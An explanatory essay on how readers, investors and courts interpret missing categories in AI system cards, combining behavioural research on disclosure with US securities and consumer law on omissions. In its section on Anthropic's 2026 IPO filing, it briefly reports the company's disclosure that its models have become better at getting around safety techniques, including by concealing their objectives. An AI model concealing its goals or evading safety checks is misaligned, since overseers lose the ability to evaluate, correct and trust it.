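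According to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012), critics later gave the films withheld from them before release an average of 30 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample, and none scored above 67. Studio executives told the researchers that publicity staff watch the finished film and, if they expect poor reviews, discuss with the marketing staff and filmmakers whether to screen it for critics.

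*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films withheld from critics before release took 10% to 30% more at the American box office than expected, given their quality, budgets, stars and other features. Audiences also rated these films lower than reviewed films that critics thought equally good, apparently because they had expected something better. Moviegoers who knew that studios tend to withhold weak films would expect little from an unreviewed one, and studios would gain nothing by withholding it.

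Brown and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people reason through different numbers of steps. Someone who takes no steps thinks studios withhold films from critics at random, and expects an unreviewed film to be average. A studio that foresees this withholds every below-average film. A moviegoer who thinks one step further expects an unreviewed film to be poor, and so on. A model with a mixture of such people fitted the data better than one in which everyone reasons perfectly.

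They warn, however, that they haven't shown that withholding a film causes it to earn more. Studios may choose films whose audiences pay little attention to critics, and horror and suspense films were heavily overrepresented among the withheld ones. The extra revenue also came mostly from 2006 to 2009, when studios withheld about 18% of films. Between 2000 and 2005 they withheld about 6%, and the difference in revenue was too small to distinguish from chance.

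Box-office figures also can't show which mistake moviegoers made. As Conversable Economist points out, some people don't know that critics haven't seen the film, while others know but conclude nothing from it. In the laboratory game, everyone could see that the screen was blank, so the players who erred must have failed to infer correctly what it meant. Moviegoers and readers of system cards could make either mistake.

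### Salad dressing without a label

Before US law required nutrition labels, manufacturers chose whether to print them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found that every low-fat salad dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones didn't. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, report his figures as labels on about 60% of medium-fat dressings and 20% of high-fat ones.

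If there had been equal numbers of each kind, two-thirds of the dressings without a label would have been high in fat and almost none would have been low, so shoppers could have inferred a good deal from a missing label. Yet Mathios found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell after labels became mandatory. The labels could hardly have put shoppers off if they had all already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. However, some may have started to think about fat only because they now saw it listed on every bottle.

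Sellers elsewhere also seem to count on customers not to assume the worst. Sah and Read cite research showing that hotels are less likely to display a low TripAdvisor rating than a high one. They also describe a comparison of two counties that introduced hygiene grades for restaurants. Kitchens became cleaner in both counties, but more so in the one that made restaurants display their grades.

### Overlooking a gap and excusing it

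Sah and Read ran six experiments on how consumers interpret information that a seller deliberately withholds. They give the example of a job applicant whose CV has an ink blot over one passage. The passage is probably unflattering if the applicant spilled the ink on purpose, but it could say anything if the employer spilled it.

In the experiments, participants responded to deliberate omissions much as they did to accidental ones, a tendency Sah and Read call strategic naivety. Even when participants realised that a seller had withheld something on purpose, they tended to guess generously about it, which Sah and Read call charitability.

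Sah and Read show how much guesses about missing information can differ, using the example of a student who took four courses and reveals three grades, A, A and B. Someone who overlooks the fourth course sees an excellent student. Someone who notices it but suspects nothing may guess the missing grade is about the same as the others. A more sceptical reader assumes the student chose her best three, so the fourth is a B at most. A reader who fully applies the theory of unraveling concludes that it is an F.

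Participants assumed the worst about missing information only when the omission was very conspicuous and they could compare several sellers side by side. They also responded differently to logically equivalent descriptions of the omission.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers lists the companies side by side and marks missing categories "not mentioned," the two features that made participants suspicious. A reader of that table would probably judge Meta's silence on automated AI research more harshly than someone who had read only Meta's card.

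Readers probably overlook omissions more often in longer cards. In another laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report the truth but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated report more than half the time, and benefited because receivers misjudged the information in it. Receivers may not have suspected that the complexity was deliberate, or may have been overconfident in their ability to work it out. A reader who struggles to understand a two-hundred-page card is unlikely to notice an omission, though the experiment doesn't imply that developers write such cards to confuse people.

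### When silence reassures and when it condemns

People draw strong conclusions from silence when they have a clear idea of what the speaker would otherwise have said. People in Harris and colleagues' study thought less of James's chances as a maths student after reading a letter that praised only his punctuality and manners.

Readers also consider what the speaker knows. In *Speaker Knowledge Influences the Comprehension of Pragmatic Inferences*, Bergen and Grodner (2012) gave people short passages in which a speaker says that some investments lost money. The speaker had either compiled the investment report meticulously or only skimmed it. People read a following sentence about "the rest" faster when the speaker had compiled the report, apparently because they had already concluded that the other investments had not lost money. They were less ready to assume this when the speaker had only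 skimmed the report.

The experiment shows that people can allow for a speaker's ignorance without effort when the text makes it obvious. But the participants were interpreting a single sentence, in about a second, so someone reading a long technical document may not stop to ask whether the developer ran a test.

Readers can also find silence reassuring. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people true and false news headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people found the false headlines without one more believable than they would have without any warnings. They seem to have read the warnings as exception reporting, assuming that fact-checkers had checked every headline and flagged whatever was wrong, when nobody had checked most of the headlines.

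The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Checked headlines then had one mark or the other, so readers could infer that a headline with neither was probably unchecked. Labelling only some AI-generated pictures may create a similar problem, because people may take every unlabelled picture for a photograph.

Sah and Read summarise research by John, Barasz and Norton that found the opposite extreme. People assumed the worst when they learned that somebody had ticked "choose not to answer" in response to a sensitive question, such as whether the person had ever cheated on a tax return.

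### Why the results differ

How readers interpret missing information depends largely on whether anything draws their attention to the gap. A film's poster and trailer don't mention that critics haven't seen it, whereas a person who ticks "choose not to answer" makes the omission visible. Most missing categories in system cards are closer to the film example, so overlooking the gap is probably the most common response among readers who don't know the developer's framework.

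Noticing an omission isn't enough to make people properly skeptical, however. Jin and colleagues' receivers knew that every blank screen was deliberate and were still too trusting. They may have judged silence less harshly than the people in the tax experiment because the hidden number was nothing to be ashamed of. A seller could have many innocent reasons for leaving a number off a page, whereas refusing to say whether you cheated on your taxes sounds like a confession. Experience also matters. In an auction experiment that Sah and Read describe, it took several rounds for buyers to assume the worst of sellers who revealed nothing.

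Whether a gap reassures or alarms readers who notice it depends on what they think the writer chooses to report. The warnings on headlines led people to expect that only problems would be reported, while the letter about James seemed to include only favourable information. Readers could interpret a system card either way, depending on the results it gives for other categories.

Readers may therefore punish a developer that writes "we are withholding our autonomy result," because it does what the person in the tax experiment did. A competitor that says nothing about the category is more likely to escape notice. If so, readers reward the less candid company, and developers have a reason to leave a category out without saying so.

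### How far the findings carry over to system cards

None of these studies used system cards, and their participants were mostly students, shoppers and moviegoers. An official who assesses models for a living knows the categories, reads many cards, and may have asked the developer about a gap before. Specialists can also point out omissions that other readers miss, which no one did for players in the laboratory experiments. For example, two researchers noticed that GPT-5.4 Pro had no published safety tests and wrote about it, so any journalist could then find out.

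The errors might also be smaller because a developer may not have run the test at all. Receivers in the secret-number game knew that the sender had seen the number, so they had good reason to suspect the worst. When no test was run, a reader who isn't suspicious is closer to the truth. In the worked example with 1,000 releases, the chance of a concern behind a gap was 41% even when developers reported only favourable results, so a reader who estimated 30% would be only slightly too trusting.

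The game, however, was far easier than reading a card, because it had one number and one possible omission, and the players knew exactly what they were not being told. Jin and colleagues caution against assuming effects of the same size in real markets, where many other things influence what people disclose and believe. It seems safe to expect that many readers will miss a gap, and that most of those who see it will not assume the worst. Measuring how many do either would require an experiment with actual cards.

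### An experiment with the four releases

The four imaginary releases would suit such an experiment because three of them have the same text on biology and cyber. Participants should include technology journalists, government officials, people who buy software for companies, and a larger sample of the public. All participants would read the same launch announcement. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to Release 1 (no card), Release 2 (nothing on autonomy), Release 3 (the general assurance) or Release 4 (the statement that the developer did not test autonomy).

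Half of each group would also see the developer's framework, which lists autonomy. If the omission changes beliefs only among these people, readers need to know what a card should contain for an omission to affect them. A separate comparison group would read the framework and the announcement a week before the launch, when nobody could expect a card yet. Their estimate of the chance of a concern would show what people believe when there is no omission to interpret.

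The order of the questions matters because asking about autonomy would alert participants to the gap. Participants should first make a practical decision, such as whether to approve the model for use in their organisation, and then list from memory the dangers the developer tested for. The researchers should wait until after these tasks to ask how likely it is that the developer tested autonomy, how likely it is that the model has a worrying capability there, and whether the developer was suggesting anything about it.

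The answers would separate the three responses to a gap, as the following table shows for readers who have seen the framework.

| How readers treat the gap | Release 2, compared with the group asked before launch | Release 3, compared with Release 2 | Release 4, compared with Release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlook it | About equally worried | Slightly less worried | Equally or more worried, because the statement points out the gap |
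| They take it as good news | Less worried | Less worried still | More worried, because the reassurance is gone |
| They take it as bad news | More worried | Less worried, if they trust the sentence | Less worried, because there is no hidden result |

Release 4 both draws attention to autonomy and explains why there is no result. To separate these effects, another group could read Release 2 with an outsider's checklist in which the row for autonomy says "no information in the card". If the checklist alarms people as much as Release 4 does, the alarm comes from drawing attention to autonomy. If it alarms them more, the explanation in Release 4 has reassured readers, and the developer does benefit from being candid.

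Comparing Releases 1 and 2 would show whether readers respond better to a partial card than to no card. If people shown no card are no more worried about autonomy than people shown a card that omits it, and are just as willing to approve the model, a developer has little commercial reason to publish a card at all.

So far the experiment would measure what readers believe, but not whether they are right. To test that, some participants could play developers. The computer would give 70% of them a test result for autonomy and the rest no result, and one model in five would have a concern. Developers could publish the result, leave it out or say that they had no test, but they could not lie. They would earn more if readers trusted the model, while readers would earn more for accurate estimates. The researchers could then calculate what share of the cards that omitted autonomy concealed a concern,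 and compare it with readers' guesses. They could also see whether the developers adopt a custom, such as exception reporting.

People's probability estimates vary widely. If their standard deviation is about 25 percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. A 10-point difference would require about 100 per group, a more realistic number for journalists and officials, who are hard to recruit.

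People paid to read a four-page card will notice omissions that a busy manager with a two-hundred-page card would miss. Researchers should therefore give at least one group a card of realistic length and a day to look at it, and record which pages those participants open.

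## When securities law treats an omission as misleading

Someone who buys shares in an AI developer can lose money if its latest system card left out a serious problem. US securities law lets investors recover some losses of this kind. Recovery depends mainly on whether the omission made something the company said misleading, so courts have had to decide what a company's words imply about what it leaves out.

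### The fuel oil that Macquarie didn't mention

Most private suits for securities fraud rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Part (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the "statements made" would be misleading without it. The leading case on omissions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

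Macquarie owned a company that stored oil and other liquids in large terminals, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is usually about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

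Moab Partners, an investor, sued. It argued that Macquarie should have disclosed the problem under Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe known trends likely to materially affect their results. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that a breach of Item 303 could support a fraud claim by itself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even when another rule required the company to disclose the information.

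The Court defined a pure omission as silence "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning" to it. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a qualification the audience needs. In the Court's illustration, a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake makes a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth. The Court also gave an example from contract law, in which a land seller tells a half-truth by revealing that there may be two new roads nearby without mentioning a third that might run through the middle of the property.

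Moab had argued that Macquarie's silence was itself misleading. Reasonable investors know that Item 303 requires companies to disclose every known trend, so they will take a report that mentions none as a sign that there is none. The reader of Release 2 reasons the same way when she concludes that the developer found no concern about autonomy.

The Court rejected Moab's argument without denying that investors think this way. It objected that Moab had ignored the words "statements made" and that the argument would turn a rule against fraud into a general duty to disclose. Companies remain liable if breaking Item 303 makes something they said misleading, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly.

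### Silence that means something

The Court's definition of a pure omission depends on whether the circumstances give the silence a meaning, and Grice and Swanson also try to explain when they do. If everyone expects a company to mention a problem and can see that it hasn't, its silence may well have a particular meaning, in which case it isn't a pure omission. But an investor still needs a statement that the silence made misleading. The Court didn't explain what happens when a silence is meaningful but no statement accompanies it.

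The Court did give one example, of a company that fails to file the entire section of its report where Item 303 disclosures belong. It thought the absence of any particular item would then have no special significance. Swanson would presumably say that failing to file an expected report conveys a good deal. The two views are compatible if the Court meant only that investors can't tell which problem the company is keeping quiet about. Similarly, the lack of a card for Release 1 may suggest that something is wrong with the developer's testing, but it doesn't draw attention to autonomy in particular.

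In a footnote, the Court declined to decide what counts as a statement, or when one is misleading as a half-truth. It also left open whether parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. That question could matter for a developer that deliberately leaves out a bad result and hopes nobody will notice. The person who plants the handkerchief in the earlier example deceives the police without telling them anything, and a court could find a scheme in similar conduct even if it found no half-truth.

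### Which inferences the law should protect

Donald Langevoort, a specialist in securities law at Georgetown University, argued in *Half-Truths* (1999) that the doctrine protects the inferences investors ordinarily draw from what a company tells them. It seems fair to hold the company to those inferences, because nobody can do business while checking every sentence for omissions, and the company benefits when investors read its statements as reasonably complete.

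One objection is that this protection has no clear limit. Every statement leaves something out, and once a share price has collapsed, almost any omission will seem to have mattered. Companies might respond by publishing less. The Court raised a version of this objection in *Macquarie*, where it worried about turning a fraud rule into a disclosure rule.

Another difficulty is that readers draw different inferences from a missing category. In the experiments on missing information, many people overlooked the gap, some found it reassuring and a few assumed the worst. A court would ask what a reasonable investor would conclude. Professional analysts, who read more closely than most shareholders, might be a sensible model for that investor, but an analyst who knows how cards are written would also know that a gap has many possible explanations. Langevoort's view therefore helps investors more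 when they can point to a sentence in the card and say what it led them to believe.

### When a company may keep quiet

A company with no duty to speak can usually stay silent. *Macquarie* repeats this rule from *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. Basic, a manufacturer, was in merger talks but publicly denied it three times. Shareholders who sold before the merger sued because they had missed the higher price. Basic could have declined to comment, but it couldn't deny the talks.

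In a footnote to *Basic*, the Court accepted that "no comment" could reveal a merger if a company truthfully denied rumours whenever they were false and said "no comment" only when they were true. Investors who had noticed the pattern would know what the next "no comment" meant. A reader who studies a developer's earlier cards to find out whether it reports by exception is looking for the same kind of pattern. But the Court treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence, so a company isn't liable for its silence merely because investors can decode it.

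*Basic* also sets the standard for materiality. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its importance to the company. A small chance that a model has reached a Critical threshold could therefore be material, because the designation might delay a flagship product for months.

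### Evidence that isn't conclusive

A developer might argue that a worrying test result was too uncertain to matter to investors. Matrixx, a drug company, made a similar argument in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Doctors had told it that some patients lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, which made up most of its sales. The company predicted strong growth without disclosing these reports. When investors sued, it argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few cases to be statistically significant.

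The Supreme Court refused to set a statistical cut-off. It reasoned that investors may reasonably care about evidence that falls short of statistical significance, since doctors and regulators act on such evidence. But a company doesn't have to disclose every complaint. Courts consider the source, content and context of the reports. A similar question would arise if a model passed an autonomy test in three of ten attempts. The developer couldn't dismiss the result just because it came from only ten attempts, but an investor would have to show why it mattered.

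Matrixx had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had shown its remedy didn't cause loss of smell, though it had run no such studies. The Court counted this among the evidence that the company had been at least reckless. A developer would be in a similar position if it implied that it had ruled out a danger it never tested its model for.

The decision also gives companies a reason to say little. The Court observed that they can control what they must disclose by controlling what they say to the market. A developer that never raises autonomy takes on less risk under Rule 10b-5(b) than one that discusses it incompletely. Readers of system cards would want the opposite incentive, since even an incomplete section shows that the developer considered the subject.

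### What an opinion implies

"We judged the model safe to release" is an opinion, and a company doesn't break securities law just because an honest opinion turns out to be wrong. But the Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) how a company can still mislead people about the basis for its opinion.

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. Investors said the company had left out warning signs it already knew about. The Court held that an opinion can be misleading if the speaker omits material facts about how it reached the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. It gave the example of a company that says it believes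 its conduct is legal but never consulted a lawyer.

The Court didn't require Omnicare to disclose every fact that counted against its opinion. Reasonable investors know that people weigh conflicting evidence before reaching a view. They also read the hedges and disclaimers around a statement and consider the industry's usual practices. A system card in which the developer explains the limits of its tests is therefore less likely to mislead than a bare assurance. *Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to claims under Rule 10b-5.

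One of those courts considered an omission by a drug company in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). The company had said it was optimistic that regulators would approve a treatment for multiple sclerosis, but didn't mention that US officials had criticised the design of its trials. The appeals court thought sophisticated investors would know that companies and regulators discuss such problems, and that officials preferred another kind of trial. Since the criticism didn't conflict with the company's optimism, leaving it out wasn't misleading. A developer could similarly argue that experienced investors know safety testing is incomplete and that a system may be judged safe overall despite some unfavourable results.

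### Warning about something that has already happened

Companies try to protect themselves by warning investors about what could go wrong. But a warning can be a half-truth if the company describes a risk as merely possible when it knows the harm has already occurred.

Facebook warned shareholders that people might misuse its users' data but didn't say that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let a suit over this go forward, even though the shareholders hadn't shown that Facebook knew, when it gave the warning, that the misuse would harm its business. Other courts have been more favourable to companies, some because they read risk warnings as statements only about the future. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed the case without deciding it, so the courts still disagree.

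A developer may face legal trouble if it warns investors that its models "could" one day behave dangerously without supervision when its own tests have already found them doing so. If the system card does not mention autonomy at all, the half-truth would be in the warning to investors, and the missing section would be part of the evidence that the developer had kept the result from them.

### Stricter rules for a public offering

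When a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if this document contains a false statement or a half-truth. Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 also covers leaving out a material fact that the company was "required" to state. The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Macquarie*, because Moab's reading of Rule 10b-5(b) would have made the extra words in Section 11 redundant.

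An investor suing under Section 11 doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but she must show that her shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Directors and underwriters can also be liable, though they have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care.

Leaving autonomy out of a system card doesn't normally breach Section 11, because the card isn't normally part of the registration statement. The investor would have to find the omission in the S-1. The SEC's general requirements for an S-1 don't list dangerous-capability tests, but companies must describe known trends under Item 303 and the main factors that make the investment risky. A company that knew a test result was likely to delay its main product would struggle to explain why neither requirement covered that result.

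### Anthropic becomes a listed company

These rules used to matter little in practice for system cards. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a gap in one model's card might make little difference to their value. Rule 10b-5 also covers private shares, so it already protected investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, but there were relatively few of them, and they could often ask the company questions before buying.

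Anthropic's listing changed this. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and made the filing public on 26 October. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, and put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* reports that in the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for its Claude models by usage and 21% came from subscriptions. A problem that stops Anthropic from releasing a model could therefore affect nearly everything it sells.

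Financial Express also reports that Anthropic agreed to sell $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to companies including Google and Nvidia. Those shares aren't part of the registered offering, so their buyers would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 or their contracts instead of Section 11.

### What Anthropic told investors about its tests

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in rival SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the risks Anthropic lists concern the tests that a system card is supposed to report. The company warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explains that Anthropic expects its models to help build their successors, which could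 arrive too quickly for the company to test properly.

Anthropic also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, quotes the company's warning that its ability to measure alignment (how well its models pursue the goals people intend) "may decline as a result". Anthropic promises to keep testing models before release but doesn't guarantee that its safety measures will work, according to *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek Newsbeast report that draws partly on Politico.

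Those accounts quote passages about testing in general but none about what Anthropic must put in a system card. A promise to test models before release is a statement, so it could be a half-truth if Anthropic already knew it would skip a category investors expected it to cover. But if Anthropic ran the test and left the result out of the card, it would not have broken that promise, which doesn't cover publication.

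Courts judge a registration statement by what was true when it took effect. If Anthropic drops a category from a card in 2027, the omission won't make its 2026 filing misleading unless the company was already planning it when the filing took effect. Otherwise, an investor would need to base a claim on the new card or on what the company had said since the filing.

Anthropic seems to have been fairly careful in disclosing risks that have already occurred. Nolan quotes it as saying that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. Mentioning these events makes it harder for investors to complain that Anthropic presented the danger as hypothetical.

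Its warning about measurement is more open to dispute. Months earlier, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its thresholds. An investor could say that Anthropic's ability to evaluate models was therefore already declining, so "may decline" understated the problem. Anthropic could answer that the card was about dangerous capabilities, while the warning is about alignment. It could also say that the card was public, so investors can hardly claim that the company concealed the information. This seems a strong defence, although it is less persuasive if the important sentence is hard to find in a two-hundred-page document.

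Commentators disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Zvi, who read the S-1 closely, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic says little about risks to everyone else. That is partly because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so a danger to the public counts as material only if a reasonable investor would also care about it.

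### Do investors care about safety tests?

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. Mint reports that the signatories include Nobel laureates and technology executives. The statement doesn't show why investors bought the shares, but if they did so partly because they trusted Anthropic's approach to safety, a bad test result would matter to them even if it never delayed a product.

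Share prices offer better evidence in principle, but there has been little time to collect it. MarketBeat's automatically written stock alert, *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, lists as negative news that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve safety and security. The shares rose 15.9% that day, but other news, including forecasts of higher revenue, could easily have outweighed the delay. The rise is therefore almost no evidence of how investors would respond to a worrying test result.

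No shareholder seems to have sued Anthropic over a system card by early December 2026, a few weeks after its shares began trading. Investors usually have little reason to sue until undisclosed information becomes public and the share price falls.

OpenAI may be next to list. It filed confidentially with the SEC in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, makes revenue its main measure of success ahead of a listing in 2027. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that he also told staff to prepare for "increasing scrutiny" as a public company and promised to keep prioritizing safeguards. Because the filing is still confidential, outsiders can't compare what OpenAI tells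 investors about its tests with what it publishes in its system cards.

### The four releases in court

Suppose the developer in the four imaginary releases is a listed American company, and an investor sues under Rule 10b-5(b) because the company left something about autonomy out of its card. She has to identify a statement and an omitted fact that made the statement misleading. Whether she can do so depends on what the developer knew.

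| Release | The developer tested autonomy and hid a bad result | The developer never tested autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no card | Pure omission | Pure omission |
| 2: card without autonomy | Arguable half-truth | Weaker argument for a half-truth |
| 3: "assessed under our framework" and "safe to release" | Half-truth if the result conflicts with the assurance | Probably a half-truth |
| 4: "not tested" | False statement | True statement |

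#### Statement and omission

Release 1 contains no statement, so the investor can't base a claim on the missing card alone. She would need a statement from elsewhere, perhaps an announcement that the developer "publishes safety results for every model".

Release 2 is the hardest case. The developer made true statements about biology and cyber, and courts often say that a company that speaks on a topic must tell the whole truth about it. The investor will say the topic was the model's dangerous capabilities, while the developer will say biology and cyber were separate topics and it kept quiet about a third.

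The land sale example supports the investor's case. A seller who lists two planned roads gives the impression that there are no others, even though each road is a separate fact. But a buyer takes the seller's list as a warning about roads in general, while a system card may read more like a set of test reports, in which a good result on biology implies nothing about autonomy. The investor's case would be much stronger if the developer had described the card as a full account of the framework's categories, or had reported on all three in every earlier card. Her case would be weaker if the developer had never run the autonomy test, because she couldn't say that it had disclosed two known problems and concealed a third.

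She can rely on a sentence in Release 3 that suggests the developer tested every category in its framework. If the developer skipped autonomy and didn't say so, that sentence would be misleading, much as a company's statement that it believes it is acting lawfully would be misleading if it had never consulted a lawyer.

A bad result doesn't necessarily make Release 3 misleading, since the developer may have added safeguards and then honestly judged the model safe. *Omnicare* doesn't require the developer to disclose every fact that weighs against that judgment. The investor would have a stronger case if the developer's own evaluators had advised against release, or if the developer had ignored its framework. So she may have a stronger case against a developer that never ran the test than against one that found a problem and dealt with it.

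If Release 4 truthfully says that the developer didn't test autonomy, the developer is protected, because an investor can't claim she thought it had. If the developer did run the test, it lied, and the investor doesn't need the half-truth doctrine.

#### Materiality

A bad autonomy result is likely to be material if it could delay the model or lead to expensive safeguards. A missing test is less clearly material. Investors might not care that a developer skipped autonomy testing for a minor update, but they might reasonably think a missing test for its most capable model hid a large risk. A court would also ask what investors already knew. If outside researchers had pointed out the gap in a widely read article, as two did with GPT-5.4 Pro, the developer could argue that the market had already taken it into account.

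#### Intent

The investor must show that the developer meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless about it. Since *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), she must also plead facts that make guilty intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. This would be difficult with Release 2 because the gap could have many innocent explanations.

She would have a better case if a manager had read the bad result and then removed the section. Her case would be harder if the people who knew about the result weren't the people who wrote the card, because courts disagree about when they may combine what different employees knew and attribute it to the company. For Release 3, she could argue that it was reckless to approve the phrase "under our framework" without checking whether the tests had been run.

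#### Connection with a trade

Fraud under Rule 10b-5 has to be connected with someone buying or selling a security, but a statement written for other readers can meet that requirement. Carter-Wallace, a drug company, argued that its medical journal advertisements for an epilepsy drug did not. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1998, because analysts valuing the company could be expected to read technical information about an important new product. A developer might similarly say that it writes system cards for engineers and policymakers, not investors, but analysts who follow Anthropic have at least as much reason to read its cards.

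A private investor also has to show that she relied on the misleading statement and that it caused her loss. Under *Basic*, courts presume that the market price of widely traded shares reflects the company's public statements, so she can establish reliance without having read the system card. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement had no effect on the price.

The general wording of Release 3 could then count against the investor. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told courts to consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it had affected the share price. If news of a dangerous autonomy result sends the shares down, the developer can argue that "We judged it safe to release" is much less specific than the news, so investors never paid extra because of that sentence. The investor would have a far better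 case if the card had said "we tested autonomy and found no concern", so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to leave such a statement out.

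## When consumer law treats an omission as misleading

A customer who pays to use a model can't sue under securities law, because she hasn't bought any shares. She has to rely on consumer law, which varies more from country to country. In the United States and Australia, an omission is misleading mainly if it would lead people to believe something false. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the main issue is whether the customer needed the omitted information.

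### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, every deception case requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, which the FTC takes to mean likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product.

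This is much easier to prove than securities fraud. *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) explains that the FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, that anyone held a false belief, or that anyone was hurt. The FTC also presumes that claims about a product's safety are material, even when the seller only implies them. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers who want to sue usually turn to their own state's consumer protection laws.

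### Three ways to leave something out

International Harvester made about 1.3 million petrol tractors with the fuel tank close to the engine, in front of the driver. If a driver opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, petrol could spray over him and catch fire. The company knew of a pattern of accidents by 1955. It later warned some owners not to open the cap on a hot tractor, but didn't mention the spray to them until 1980, when it wrote to about 630,000 customers.

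The FTC accused the company of deceiving its customers by staying silent. An administrative law judge agreed, but on appeal the agency's commissioners decided the silence was not deceptive. Their opinion distinguishes three kinds of omission.

One kind of misleading omission is the half-truth, which securities law also recognises. For example, the makers of Geritol, a vitamin and iron tonic, advertised it as a remedy for tiredness without saying that most tired people are tired for reasons other than a lack of vitamins or iron.

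A seller can also imply something false by keeping quiet. Buyers assume that a product that looks new is new and that a book is complete, so a seller must tell them if the product is used or the book is abridged. The commissioners imagined an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles an hour. Buyers presumably assume that any car can reach 55, so the seller would have to tell them that this one can't. Just by offering goods for sale, a seller implies that they are reasonably fit for their ordinary use and free of gross safety hazards.

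The FTC still applies this kind of reasoning to new practices. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Let's Try This Again* (2026), a note from an American law firm, reports that in August the agency proposed a policy on prices tailored to each customer using personal data. Under the proposal, a business could violate Section 5 by failing to disclose that it had personalised a price. Without that disclosure, shoppers would presumably assume that everyone sees the same price.

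The commissioners' last category is the pure omission, which they defined in nearly the same words the Supreme Court used in *Macquarie* forty years later.

### Why a pure omission isn't deceptive

The commissioners gave two reasons for not treating pure omissions as deceptive. One is that customers can be wrong about anything, so a duty to correct all their mistakes would have no limit. Some people who buy canned beans want to know the sodium content, and others may care about the canner's policy on trade with Chile. A television advertisement that answered everyone's questions would consist mostly of disclaimers.

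The other reason is that a seller who doesn't mention something often hasn't decided to hide it. The FTC can presume that stopping a false claim will help consumers, but it has to weigh the costs and benefits before forcing a company to add information, because doing so might do more harm than good.

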